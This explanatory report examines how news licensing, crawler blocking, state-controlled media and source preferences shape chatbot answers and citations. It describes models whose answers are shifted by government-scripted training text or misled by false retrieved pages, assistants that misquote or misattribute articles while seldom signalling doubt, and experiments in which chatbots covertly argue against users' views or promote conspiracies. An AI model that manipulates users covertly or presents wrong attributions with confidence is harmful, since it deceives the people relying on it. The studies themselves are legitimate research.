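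In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) asked what an AI company would lose by respecting robots.txt. They trained two small models, one with and one without the sites that had blocked any of a list of AI crawlers by January 2025. Those sites made up 8% of the training text. The average score on general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5% with them and 42.8% without them. When the researchers also removed another 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6%.

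Other sites had copied much of what the publishers withheld. Excluding the blocked sites reduced the share of documents sharing a long run of words with the *New York Times* site only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining documents were republished articles. On 1,000 questions drawn from *Times* articles, the model trained without the blocked sites got 27.5% right, and the model trained with them got 28.9%. That difference of 14 questions could easily be chance, though Fan and colleagues describe it as a loss of specific knowledge.

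The blocked sites mattered more in two other areas. Restoring medical sites late in training raised a model's score on health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. The model without the blocked sites was worse at resisting false statements written to mislead it, and the researchers think newspaper articles may help models resist them. For a system that people ask about news, this weakness could be more serious than missing a few facts.

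The experiment used models with 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot has. Jia and Nagaraj found no effect of Books3 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so tests on models about a fifth of that size were unlikely to show much about what newspapers add to a large model's memory. The experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to read and reason without newspapers.

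The publishers suing in New York say that OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts also accept that the models could learn to generalise without news. That makes it harder to argue that a chatbot's capability comes from a newspaper archive. The archive's value lies more in particular facts that few other sites report.

### What state-controlled media does to answers

The clearest evidence that control over the supply of text affects a model's answers comes from research on governments. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, five of them on China. The data included about 530,000 newspaper articles that matched government-written scripts, and about 199,000 more from an official app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas.

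The researchers searched for long overlaps with this material in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset. They found overlaps in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still take in most of the text.

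The researchers then gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, additional training on Chinese text. One version got government-scripted news, another got unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third got ordinary web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's answers. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects.

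After 64,000 documents of extra training, the researchers asked each version of the model whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web pages said it was. The one trained on scripted news replied that China "is a democratic country". Neither answer was qualified, so training on scripted news had reversed what the model treated as true.

This is strong evidence that scripted text can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much such text has changed ChatGPT's. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The experiment also gave the model a high concentration of one kind of text, while a commercial developer mixes such articles with much other text.

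Waight and colleagues looked for the same effect in commercial models by asking political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared translated answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language had produced them. On questions about China, they judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on other questions. When another AI model did the judging, the gap was wider for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5, so the problem persisted in larger models.

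Ordinary people writing in Chinese may also be more favourable to China than people writing in English, which could produce the same pattern without any scripts. To see whether media control mattered elsewhere, the researchers compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the Chinese results being part of a general pattern. Companies have since replaced the models used in the original tests, and the researchers report repeating three of the six studies on newer ones.

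Publishers' refusals to allow crawling may be making this worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined news outlets owned or funded by governments in a large public collection of English web pages. Some of these outlets, such as the BBC, are editorially independent, while others, such as Russia's RT, are government-controlled. The controlled outlets' share of the group's pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came after late 2024, when the number of pages from the independent outlets fell several-fold. The paper attributes this fall to publishers opting out of crawling.

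The 93% is less alarming than it sounds, because state media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of all pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the shares shows that controlled outlets grew only slightly, from about 0.14% of the collection to 0.18%, while independent ones almost vanished, falling from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The researchers also applied the 2025 labels, which count Voice of America as controlled, to every year. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share of state media pages rose from 33% to 82%.

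State media matters more in languages with little other text online. It supplied 17.8% of the web pages in Uyghur and 7.8% of those in Belarusian, and over half of those state media pages came from controlled outlets. A model has few other accounts of events in the places where these languages are spoken.

Developers can filter propaganda out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian state propaganda, partly because Russian law punishes people for publishing the opposite view on some subjects. This seems reasonable, but it means that a developer, rather than a government, decides which claims a model learns, and few developers publish their filters.

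### When a page contradicts the model or another page

A retrieved page can override what a model learned in training, even when the page is wrong. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou gave six models documents with altered facts, such as false drug doses and sports records. The models replaced a correct answer with the false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false figure was wildly implausible or when they had been confident of the correct one. Because models tend to follow retrieved pages, a chatbot can report last night's vote, but it can also repeat a false press release.

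Training still has some influence when retrieved pages disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models tended to favor the page that matched what they had learned in training. If a city had rejected tram proposals for thirty years, a model might therefore favor an outdated page reporting another rejection over this morning's report to the contrary.

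Their own experiment tested whether the name of the source matters. They gave 13 open models two tables about the same invented person, building or organization, identical except for one detail, such as a date of birth. They then attributed the tables to invented newspapers, government agencies, social media users or private individuals. Because everything was fictional, the models couldn't rely on memory. The measure was the change in the probability of an answer:

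source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | sources not named)

Suppose a model gives the date in table A a 50% probability when neither table names a source, and 62% when table A is attributed to a newspaper and table B to a stranger. Its preference for the newspaper is then 12 percentage points. Across the models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and, slightly, those from the same place as the subject.

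Models often switched to a less trusted source's claim when it appeared more than once. This is a problem for news because dozens of sites may copy one press release or one mistaken agency report, and a model may treat the copies as separate support. Schuster and colleagues used additional training to reduce the effect of repetition by as much as 79%, while keeping most of the models' original preferences between sources.

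Many models also picked a side when they had no basis to. The researchers showed them the conflicting tables without any sources and added the option "Can't be answered". Two OLMo-2 models gave that option a probability of 0.2%, while one version of Qwen2.5 gave it 59%. Naming the sources made little difference for most models. How likely a model is to indicate a conflict therefore depends heavily on how its developer trains it, and a user who sees one confident answer won't know that the pages disagreed.

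The pages a model retrieves can determine its answer about a real dispute. Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. When a model could retrieve only state media from the country whose language the question used, its answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest with English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. When the model retrieved from all the claimants' media, its answers were more consistent across languages.

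Retrieving state media also lowered agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact, in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 tests, which is unsurprising because the models were given the same source used to judge their answers. The models were from 2024, and nobody has yet repeated the test on current ones.

### How much the outlet's name matters

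Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models, most of them small, pairs of news stories with the same meaning but the names of different real outlets. They asked which story had higher journalistic standards. A model with no preference would choose each outlet about half the time. Larger models had the strongest preferences and largely agreed with one another. CNN and the BBC ranked high and Fox News ranked low.

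The models didn't always identify an outlet under a different label. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given its full name, but in only 53% when given its X handle, @apfactcheck. An impostor with a convincing name might therefore be chosen more often than the real organization under an abbreviation.

The researchers then used articles about 3,855 real events from AllSides, a site that presents a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each. Most of the models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names but not the articles, the choices shifted with the names, so a right-leaning article labelled as coming from a left-leaning outlet was more likely to be chosen. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference.

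This could help explain why right-leaning outlets received hardly any of the news citations in Yang's 2025 data, although missing search results could have the same effect. The preference may be reasonable, since a reader with two conflicting reports and no time to check them might sensibly trust the outlet with the better record. It becomes a problem when a model gives more weight to the outlet's name than to what the article says.

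In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens, though with products, hotels and research papers instead of news. They gave 4,822 requests to 12 models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and compared pairs of search results in which one result met all the same requirements as the other except one.

| Where the two results came from | How often the model chose the worse one |
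|---|---|
| Worse from a favoured site, better from a disfavoured site | 68% |
| Both from sites the model neither favoured nor disfavoured | 19% |
| Worse from a disfavoured site, better from a favoured site | 2% |

These are medians for cases in which the model chose exactly one of the two. Hiding the sites' names and addresses weakened the preference, and putting a favoured site's name on the same result made models choose it more often. So the name itself affected the choice, apart from any difference in the sites' quality.

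Song and colleagues also found one way training can create such preferences. Developers often train models on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. When the better answer usually came from a certain site, the models learned to prefer that site. Missing information strengthened the preference, apparently because the models relied on assumptions about the source instead. Supplying the information weakened it, as did a prompt aimed at those assumptions. The prompt's effect suggests that the plain instruction Khan and colleagues used was too general.

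If news works the same way, a paywall hurts a little-known newspaper in two ways. The model receives only two sentences of the report, without the vote count, and it assesses the rest by the newspaper's name, about which it has little information. A licence that delivered the full text would then help that newspaper more than a famous one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Quotation and attribution

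A model can receive the right article and still misquote it or credit someone else. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested ChatGPT's search feature soon after OpenAI launched it. For *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave ChatGPT 200 quotations from 20 publications and asked where each had come from. Its answers were wrong or partly wrong 153 times, and it indicated only seven times that it couldn't answer accurately. The errors included quotations from publishers that had deals with OpenAI. For one article from *The New York Times*, which blocked OpenAI's crawlers, ChatGPT cited a site that had copied the piece without credit.

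*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a larger follow-up published in March 2025, tested eight chatbots on excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers. It asked each chatbot to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity's free version to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 answers.

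Contracts and crawler access didn't prevent the errors. The *San Francisco Chronicle* belongs to Hearst, which has a deal with OpenAI, and the newspaper also allowed OpenAI's search crawler. ChatGPT correctly identified one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. Ten excerpts are too few to show that licensed newspapers do worse than others. People also rarely paste in a paragraph and ask who wrote it, as the test did, and a chatbot that fails at this might still answer a question about the news correctly.

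In a test closer to normal use, published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity temporary access to its website, asked them 100 questions about the news and had its journalists check the answers. The journalists found that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates, and that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or didn't appear in the article.

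The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a much larger test with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

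The broadcasters judged how assistants treated their own work, and they have an interest in finding faults. But a wrong date or an invented quotation is hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion. All of these tests are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models, so the error rates may have changed.

### Whether a licence makes answers more accurate

A licence can plausibly prevent errors caused by missing text, such as a wrong vote count when the correct one is behind a paywall. The benefit should be greatest for exclusive or paywalled reporting and close to zero for a result that every outlet has published.

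There is much less reason to think a licence prevents errors once the model has the text. The BBC gave four assistants access to its site, and they still changed its numbers and quotations. None of OpenAI's announced deals is known to set a maximum error rate. Nobody appears to have compared how accurately ChatGPT answered questions about a newspaper's reporting before and after the newspaper signed a deal.

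Licensing an archive for training probably helps a model recall its contents a little better. In Jia and Nagaraj's test, full access to a book raised the GPT models' accuracy by two or three percentage points, and by more for obscure books. By that measure, the archives of small local newspapers with no competitors would add most to what a chatbot knows, but AI companies have mostly signed deals with large, famous publishers.

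## How concentrated authority over facts has become

AI companies have signed licensing deals mostly with large publishers, but licensed publishers supply only a small share of what chatbots cite. OtterlyAI and PressRanger counted about 1.87 million citations to 314 licensed websites in June 2026, or 1.4% of the 129.3 million citations in their data. Five media groups received 69% of the citations to licensed websites, or about 1% of all citations. The companies that make the chatbots seem to have more control than these publishers over what chatbots treat as true.

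Comscore estimated that in June 2026 ChatGPT received 50% of US prompts across seven assistants and Gemini received 30%. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, was therefore between 0.35 and 0.38, depending on how the other five split the remaining 20%. That is as concentrated as a market shared by fewer than three equal companies, and the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. Concentration among the assistants has fallen since January, when Comscore's estimates put the index above 0.52. The news outlets that OpenAI's models cited in 2025 were much less concentrated, with an index of only about 0.08.

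### What each company can decide alone

An AI company can change which sources appear in millions of answers overnight without asking anyone. When ChatGPT's searches changed on August 8, 2026, editorial sites lost about a third of their links. An AI company also decides how much of an article reaches the model and, through training, how the model handles conflicting sources. It can use a publisher's work without consent, at least until a court stops it. Karen Rønde, who runs the organisation that negotiates for almost the entire Danish news industry, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on Danish news but won't pay for it. No Danish publisher has a deal with OpenAI, and Rønde's organisation is now suing the company.

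A large publisher can decide only about its own articles. When the BBC refused OpenAI permission, ChatGPT simply answered from other outlets.

News agencies have more influence than any single newspaper because other outlets republish their reports. Reuters and the Associated Press together received over a third of the news citations that OpenAI's models gave in 2025. The consultant David Buttle told the Reuters Institute that he expects AI systems fed by licensed newswires to meet the demand for straightforward news reporting, while other publishers move towards analysis and opinion. If he is right, chatbots may come to depend on two or three agencies for basic facts about events. That would work for a presidential election, but the agencies probably sent no reporters to local events like the tram vote.

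Some companies also have a lot of control because they influence which web pages AI systems can reach or use. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026) that Cloudflare handles about 20% of the world's internet traffic. Its default block on AI crawlers therefore affects a great many sites. Google ranks the pages behind its own AI answers, and Resoneo found that it also supplies many of the results that free ChatGPT users get on breaking news. ChatGPT and Gemini may therefore be less independent of each other on breaking news than they look.

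### Three tiers of publishers

Radsch and her colleague Karina Montoya make the fullest case for worry in their 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*. They held more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*.

The licensing market can be divided into three tiers. At the top, a few large publishers have bilateral deals. In the middle, more than a dozen intermediaries, including TollBit, ProRata, Cloudflare and Microsoft, detect crawlers, charge them for access or distribute revenue. At the bottom are the publishers that nobody pays. In her essay for Brookings, Radsch describes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and Indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English and specialist outlets as "effectively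 absent" from the market.

The top tier is narrow partly because bilateral deals take time, and Radsch told The Capitol Forum that OpenAI has only a couple of people negotiating them with publishers. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. This fits its deals with Axel Springer in Germany, Prisa in Spain and GEDI in Italy, but OpenAI has signed both *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro* in France, two groups in India, several publishers in Britain and many in the United States.

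Where OpenAI has a single partner, the global figure of 1.4% may understate that partner's influence. Springer's Welt.de received up to 49% of ChatGPT's citations in the German test by Agora Digitale Transformation. If the deal is part of the reason, OpenAI's choice of partner gave one owner a lot of influence over what Germans read about current politics. The political effect is unclear, since the Hamburg researchers found that the average leaning of ChatGPT's sources stayed close to that of the German public. But in a smaller country with one dominant, partisan newspaper, the sources might lean further from the public.

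Radsch is right that the bottom tier gets almost no money, but chatbots still rely heavily on small specialist publishers. When OtterlyAI and PressRanger examined questions about 16 American industries in August 2026, niche and trade publications received 75.8% of the news citations and beat general-interest outlets in every industry except finance and insurance. Licensed publishers received only 17.2% of the citations to niche and trade publications, so AI companies mostly don't pay the specialist publishers that chatbots cite.

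There are no comparable figures for local newspapers, which may be worse off. A report on a council vote interests one city, while a trade magazine about packaging machinery has readers, advertisers and search results all over the world. Li and colleagues found that state media already supplies much of the web text in minority languages such as Uyghur. If the few independent outlets in such a language close, or block crawlers because nobody pays them, chatbots will have little to draw on besides the government's account. More generally, according to a European Parliament study cited by Radsch, voluntary licensing leads to selective deals, which produce biased datasets.

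### Selling publishers the remedy

Radsch also describes a "double bind". Publishers lose readers to AI answers, which pushes them towards licensing their content, and they increasingly have to license it through the companies that took their readers.

This describes Google well. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that Google used to crawl two pages for each visitor it sent to a publisher, and now crawls 13 to 16. Part of that rise could come from heavier crawling, but Penske's evidence on lost clicks also suggests that Google is sending publishers fewer visitors. Microsoft also runs an assistant and a content marketplace, but it had far fewer readers to take, since Google supplied about 80% of the outside visits to TollBit's publishers. Cloudflare doesn't fit the description, because it has no answer engine that competes with newspapers and its power comes from the default setting.

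Radsch expects the big companies to gain control of the middle tier by setting its standards and holding its data, without needing exclusive contracts. Start-ups could also sell themselves to those companies or run out of investors. She points to the fees as an early sign. TollBit charges publishers nothing, ProRata keeps half of the revenue, and Radsch compares a cut of 30% with what Apple and Google have taken in their app stores. This is a forecast, and the intermediaries have so far paid publishers so little that owning one would give a company little power. One reason, which Radsch also identifies, is that AI companies can often take the same pages for free. The share of AI bots bypassing publishers' voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute.

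Licensing might also concentrate the AI industry. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that only a few large AI companies can afford good data, and that better data brings them "exponential returns". The cost is a real barrier. Radsch adds that small AI companies can't risk using unlicensed material, or promise to cover their customers' legal bills as Microsoft and Google can. The claim about returns looks much weaker. Fan and colleagues' small models lost little without the sites that block AI crawlers, and newspapers improved the Norwegian models only modestly. A start-up without licences could probably still build a capable model, but it would have more trouble providing recent news.

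### Reasons for less worry

News is a small part of what answer engines cite. It received 7.2% of the citations that OtterlyAI and PressRanger counted, with the highest share, 14.0%, in Claude's answers. The rest went to companies' own pages, blogs, government sites, forums, encyclopedias and videos. Publishers therefore can't control most answers, with or without contracts. But OtterlyAI sells its monitoring to marketers, so its prompts probably concern products more often than public affairs, and the share of news would be much higher for a question about a council vote. News's small share isn't reassuring in itself either, because some of the other sources aren't neutral, such as a company's page about its own herbicide.

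Several of the most-cited outlets also had no licensing deal. The personal finance sites NerdWallet and Bankrate, the health site Healthline, and the German publications Finanztip and *Handelsblatt* each received more citations than every licensed publisher except Forbes and TechRadar. This is strong evidence that publishers can be cited without a contract, but weaker evidence that the system is open to newcomers, because all five are established names and only *Handelsblatt* is a newspaper.

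The engines also differ, and no single publisher dominated all five in Agora's test. A mistake in one engine won't necessarily appear in the others, which protects people who compare them, but someone who uses only ChatGPT gets no benefit from Gemini's differences.

One objection is that people have always depended on gatekeepers. Newspaper editors decided what to print, and later Google decided what to list. Radsch puts Google's share of search traffic at about 85%, which alone gives search a concentration index of at least 0.72, roughly twice the index for AI assistants. By this measure, people who switch from Google Search to chatbots are moving to a less concentrated market.

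There are at least as many gatekeepers as before, but each has more control over what the reader is told, and outsiders can check less of it. Google's results page listed about ten links, often with conflicting accounts, and left the reader to choose among them. A chatbot makes that choice for the reader and writes one account, with a few links that many readers don't open. An editor also made one choice for all readers, so a critic could buy two newspapers and compare them. ChatGPT's sources vary from one run to the next, and nobody outside OpenAI can see what it told everyone else.

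### Medical journals and the tools doctors use

Medicine is a good test of whether exclusive licences could give one company control over facts, because a few journals publish many of the most influential trials. OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from medical literature. OpenEvidence (2025) announced a multi-year agreement covering everything that the *New England Journal of Medicine* and four sister publications have published since 1990. The company then licensed the full text of 13 JAMA Network journals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. A deal with the publisher Wiley added the Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many trials. Cochrane says that more than 40% of US physicians use OpenEvidence.

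The main agreements aren't exclusive, although Sacra's *OpenEvidence's licensed journal moat* describes the agreements as exclusive and says that OpenEvidence's advantage relies on them. In April 2026, Abridge, whose software turns doctors' conversations with patients into medical notes, announced its own multi-year agreements with the publishers of both NEJM and JAMA (Abridge, 2026). It already used UpToDate, an established medical reference that competes with OpenEvidence.

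A narrower exclusive right seems to exist. EBSCO announced in *DynaMed Advances Clinical Decision Making with Same-Day Access* that its reference tool, DynaMed, would carry summaries of NEJM articles on the day of publication, through what it calls an "exclusive relationship" with the journal. This gives DynaMed a head start with one kind of summary, but it can't give DynaMed sole use of the findings, which copyright doesn't protect.

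A rival's harder problem is assembling the full texts. A trial's abstract usually gives the main result, but a doctor may need to know which patients the researchers excluded, or how many stopped taking the drug because of side effects. A start-up that wants to answer such questions lawfully may have to negotiate with NEJM, JAMA, Wiley and others. Abridge, which says it serves 250 large health systems, could do that. None of the announcements gives a price, so it is hard to tell how small a company could be and still afford such deals.

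It is also unclear how much the licences improve the answers. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, general-purpose models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate on three tests, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

| System | Medical licensing exam questions | Realistic healthcare conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Best general model | 97.4% (Gemini) | 88.0% (GPT) |
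| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate | 88.4% | 61.3% |

OpenEvidence finished 25 points behind GPT in the conversations, which suggests that licensed journals did not give it a decisive advantage on these tests. However, one reviewer of the first draft thought the basic observation might be "directionally correct" but saw "fundamental flaws" in the study's design and conclusions (the journal's *Peer Review File*). Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, calls the study contested and regards the effect on patients as the more critical question. Exam questions are also a poor test of what a content licence adds, because they cover settled knowledge that a general model can learn from textbooks and websites. A licence should help most with new research, such as a trial published last month.

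OpenEvidence seems to cite real papers. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references it gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most references were recent and came from high-impact journals, though some specialties relied more than others on a few journals. The researchers didn't assess whether the references supported OpenEvidence's answers.

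A company could become dominant in medicine without any exclusive licence. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that in December 2026 OpenEvidence began offering US hospitals free deployment across their whole systems, connected to patients' electronic records. Hughes calls the market highly competitive. A smaller company would find a free product hard to match if it had to pay several journals before signing its first hospital. If most doctors ended up using one tool, its ranking of trials would matter a great deal, even if every competitor could buy the same journals.

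### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Wikipedia has a lot of influence over chatbots but almost no power to withhold its text. It received almost 15% of the citations in the API answers that the Hamburg researchers collected. Its licence lets anyone copy the text, so the Wikimedia Foundation can't sell exclusive rights or cut off a company it dislikes. The foundation sells a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, but customers pay for fast, reliable delivery of text they could copy for free. NEJM, by contrast, can refuse to supply its full text to a chatbot.

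Wikipedia still carries risks as a common source. If an article gives the wrong year for a treaty, every assistant that relies on it may repeat the error, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. The volunteers who write Wikipedia can also be fooled, as the citations to Pravda sites showed. But control over its content is shared, and anyone can see who changed a sentence and when, read the argument about it and correct it.

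Elon Musk's xAI does the same job alone with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia it writes using AI. The company also makes the chatbot Grok, so it can influence both the reference work and the system that consults it. It also influences competitors' products, since ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cite Grokipedia despite its long backlog of suggested corrections. Citing an AI-written encyclopedia also makes mistakes harder to trace. If one model invents a detail in a Grokipedia article and another model cites the article, the citation looks like evidence for the invented detail.

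OpenAI and Google could stop citing Grokipedia at any time, so its reach depends on decisions by the companies that run the larger answer engines, much as Reddit's did.

### How far answers move opinion

Control over answers matters less if answers hardly change what people think. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

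Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the researchers estimated equivalent effects of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

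An answer engine with skewed sources is more like the covert chatbot than the open one, because its users didn't ask for a debate and any one subject comes up only occasionally. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly turn most of its users against a policy they already have views on. If one voter in five used such a chatbot and the 1-point effect carried over to a referendum, the result would shift by 0.2 points, enough to matter only in a very close vote.

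But Velez and colleagues measured attitudes, whereas people often ask chatbots about facts on which they have no prior view. The resident who asks ChatGPT about the tram vote has nothing to weigh against the answer and will probably believe it even if it's wrong. The experiment can't show how often that happens, or what happens when teachers and journalists repeat the error to people who never used the chatbot.

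Other experiments suggest that a written answer can be fairly persuasive when someone reads it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers asked people how far they agreed with statements about British politics. A conversation with GPT-4o moved agreement 2.94 points (41%) further than a fixed message written by the AI, so the message moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. However, the researchers had told the model to persuade, and the participants had agreed to read what it wrote.

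The instructions a company gives its model can make a large difference to what users believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models substantially raised belief in the theory when told to argue for it, and lowered belief when told to argue against it. When the researchers also told the models to give only accurate information, the arguments for conspiracies lost most of their effect. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to make them.

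That remedy would do less about skewed sources. It is hard to promote a false conspiracy theory using only true statements, but easy to defend one side of a real dispute that way. A chatbot that got all its information about the tram from the opposition could accurately report the cost, the noise and the lost parking spaces, and leave out the passengers. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that models persuade mainly by presenting a lot of relevant evidence, which suggests the choice of facts matters even when each fact is correct.

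The models can persuade. The opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included elite debaters, four of them world champions. Felix Simon of Oxford accepts that AI systems are persuasive but argues, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), that using this to influence real events may be harder. The 1-point result supports him on political attitudes.

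Surveys of attitudes may miss some effects. Gorodnichenko and Heil's *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026) studied about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. The assistant generally advised them to cut back. The conversation changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of inflation stayed largely the same. A chatbot that took its financial advice from one bank's website could similarly change what customers did with their savings, and a survey of their opinions might not detect the change.

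## Rules on who is paid and included

Most of the publishers that chatbots cite get no money from AI companies. Proposed remedies include joint licences, royalties set by law, compulsory bargaining and orders from competition regulators. Any of these could lead to more publishers being paid without changing which ones a chatbot draws on.

### What publishers earn without new rules

Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has been quietly expanding a scheme that pays publishers according to the value of their content. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) describes what seems to be the same scheme. It reports that Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, with one early entrant getting more than $1 million a year and small and midsize sites getting less than 0.1%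 of their advertising revenue. At that rate, a local newspaper that earns $500,000 a year from advertising would get less than $500 a year.

Charging for each page doesn't bring in much either. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide by Prebid, an advertising technology group. At $0.001 a page, a newspaper whose tram report ChatGPT loaded 48 times a day would earn just under five cents a day from it. Direct deals let the publisher keep the whole fee, but they go mostly to the largest publishing groups.

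Low prices don't prove that the market has failed. If a television station publishes the same vote count for free online, a newspaper's report adds little to a chatbot's answer, and a price near zero may be about right. Legislators would also struggle to set a better price in a market that is only about three years old.

This defence would be stronger if publishers could effectively refuse, because the price partly reflects their weak bargaining position. The newspaper that sent a reporter to a four-hour meeting also had to pay for that reporting, an expense that everyone who repeats the result avoids.

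### Collective licences

A collective licence covers many publishers at once and divides the fees among them by a common rule. The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a non-profit, launched on November 12, 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). It was previously called the RSL Collective, after Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a website state its terms to crawlers. Its first customer is Yahoo, for a new answer engine called Scout.

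Yahoo pays one blanket fee based on revenue. ILC co-founder Doug Leeds declined to give the amount, as Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. The collective planned to keep a percentage for its costs, as the American songwriters' society ASCAP does, and pass on the rest. Publishers pay nothing to join, can leave after a month and can still make their own deals, according to Veseling (2026) in *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*. The Reuters Institute adds that they can withdraw particular content or opt out of a licence with a particular AI company.

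Leeds compares the model to Spotify, but says articles vary, whereas "a song is a song is a song." The ILC therefore considers how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses, for what purpose, and whether it credits the publisher. Deck (2026) quotes an example in which content that an AI product uses to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results that it displays and credits to the Associated Press.

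An invented example shows what such a rule rewards. Suppose the collective has $14,000 to share and gives each publisher points:

points = answers × amount used × weight for the kind of use × weight for credit

The amount is measured in units of 100 words. Checking a fact has a weight of 1, and displaying text has a weight of 3. Giving credit has a weight of 1.5, and giving no credit has a weight of 1. These weights are invented too.

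| Publisher | Use in each answer | Answers | Points per answer | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | 50 words, to check the tram vote, without credit | 1,000 | 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 | $500 |
| News agency | 100 words of election results, displayed with credit | 1,000 | 1 × 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 | $4,500 |
| Review site | 200 words on winter coats, displayed with credit | 1,000 | 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 | $9,000 |

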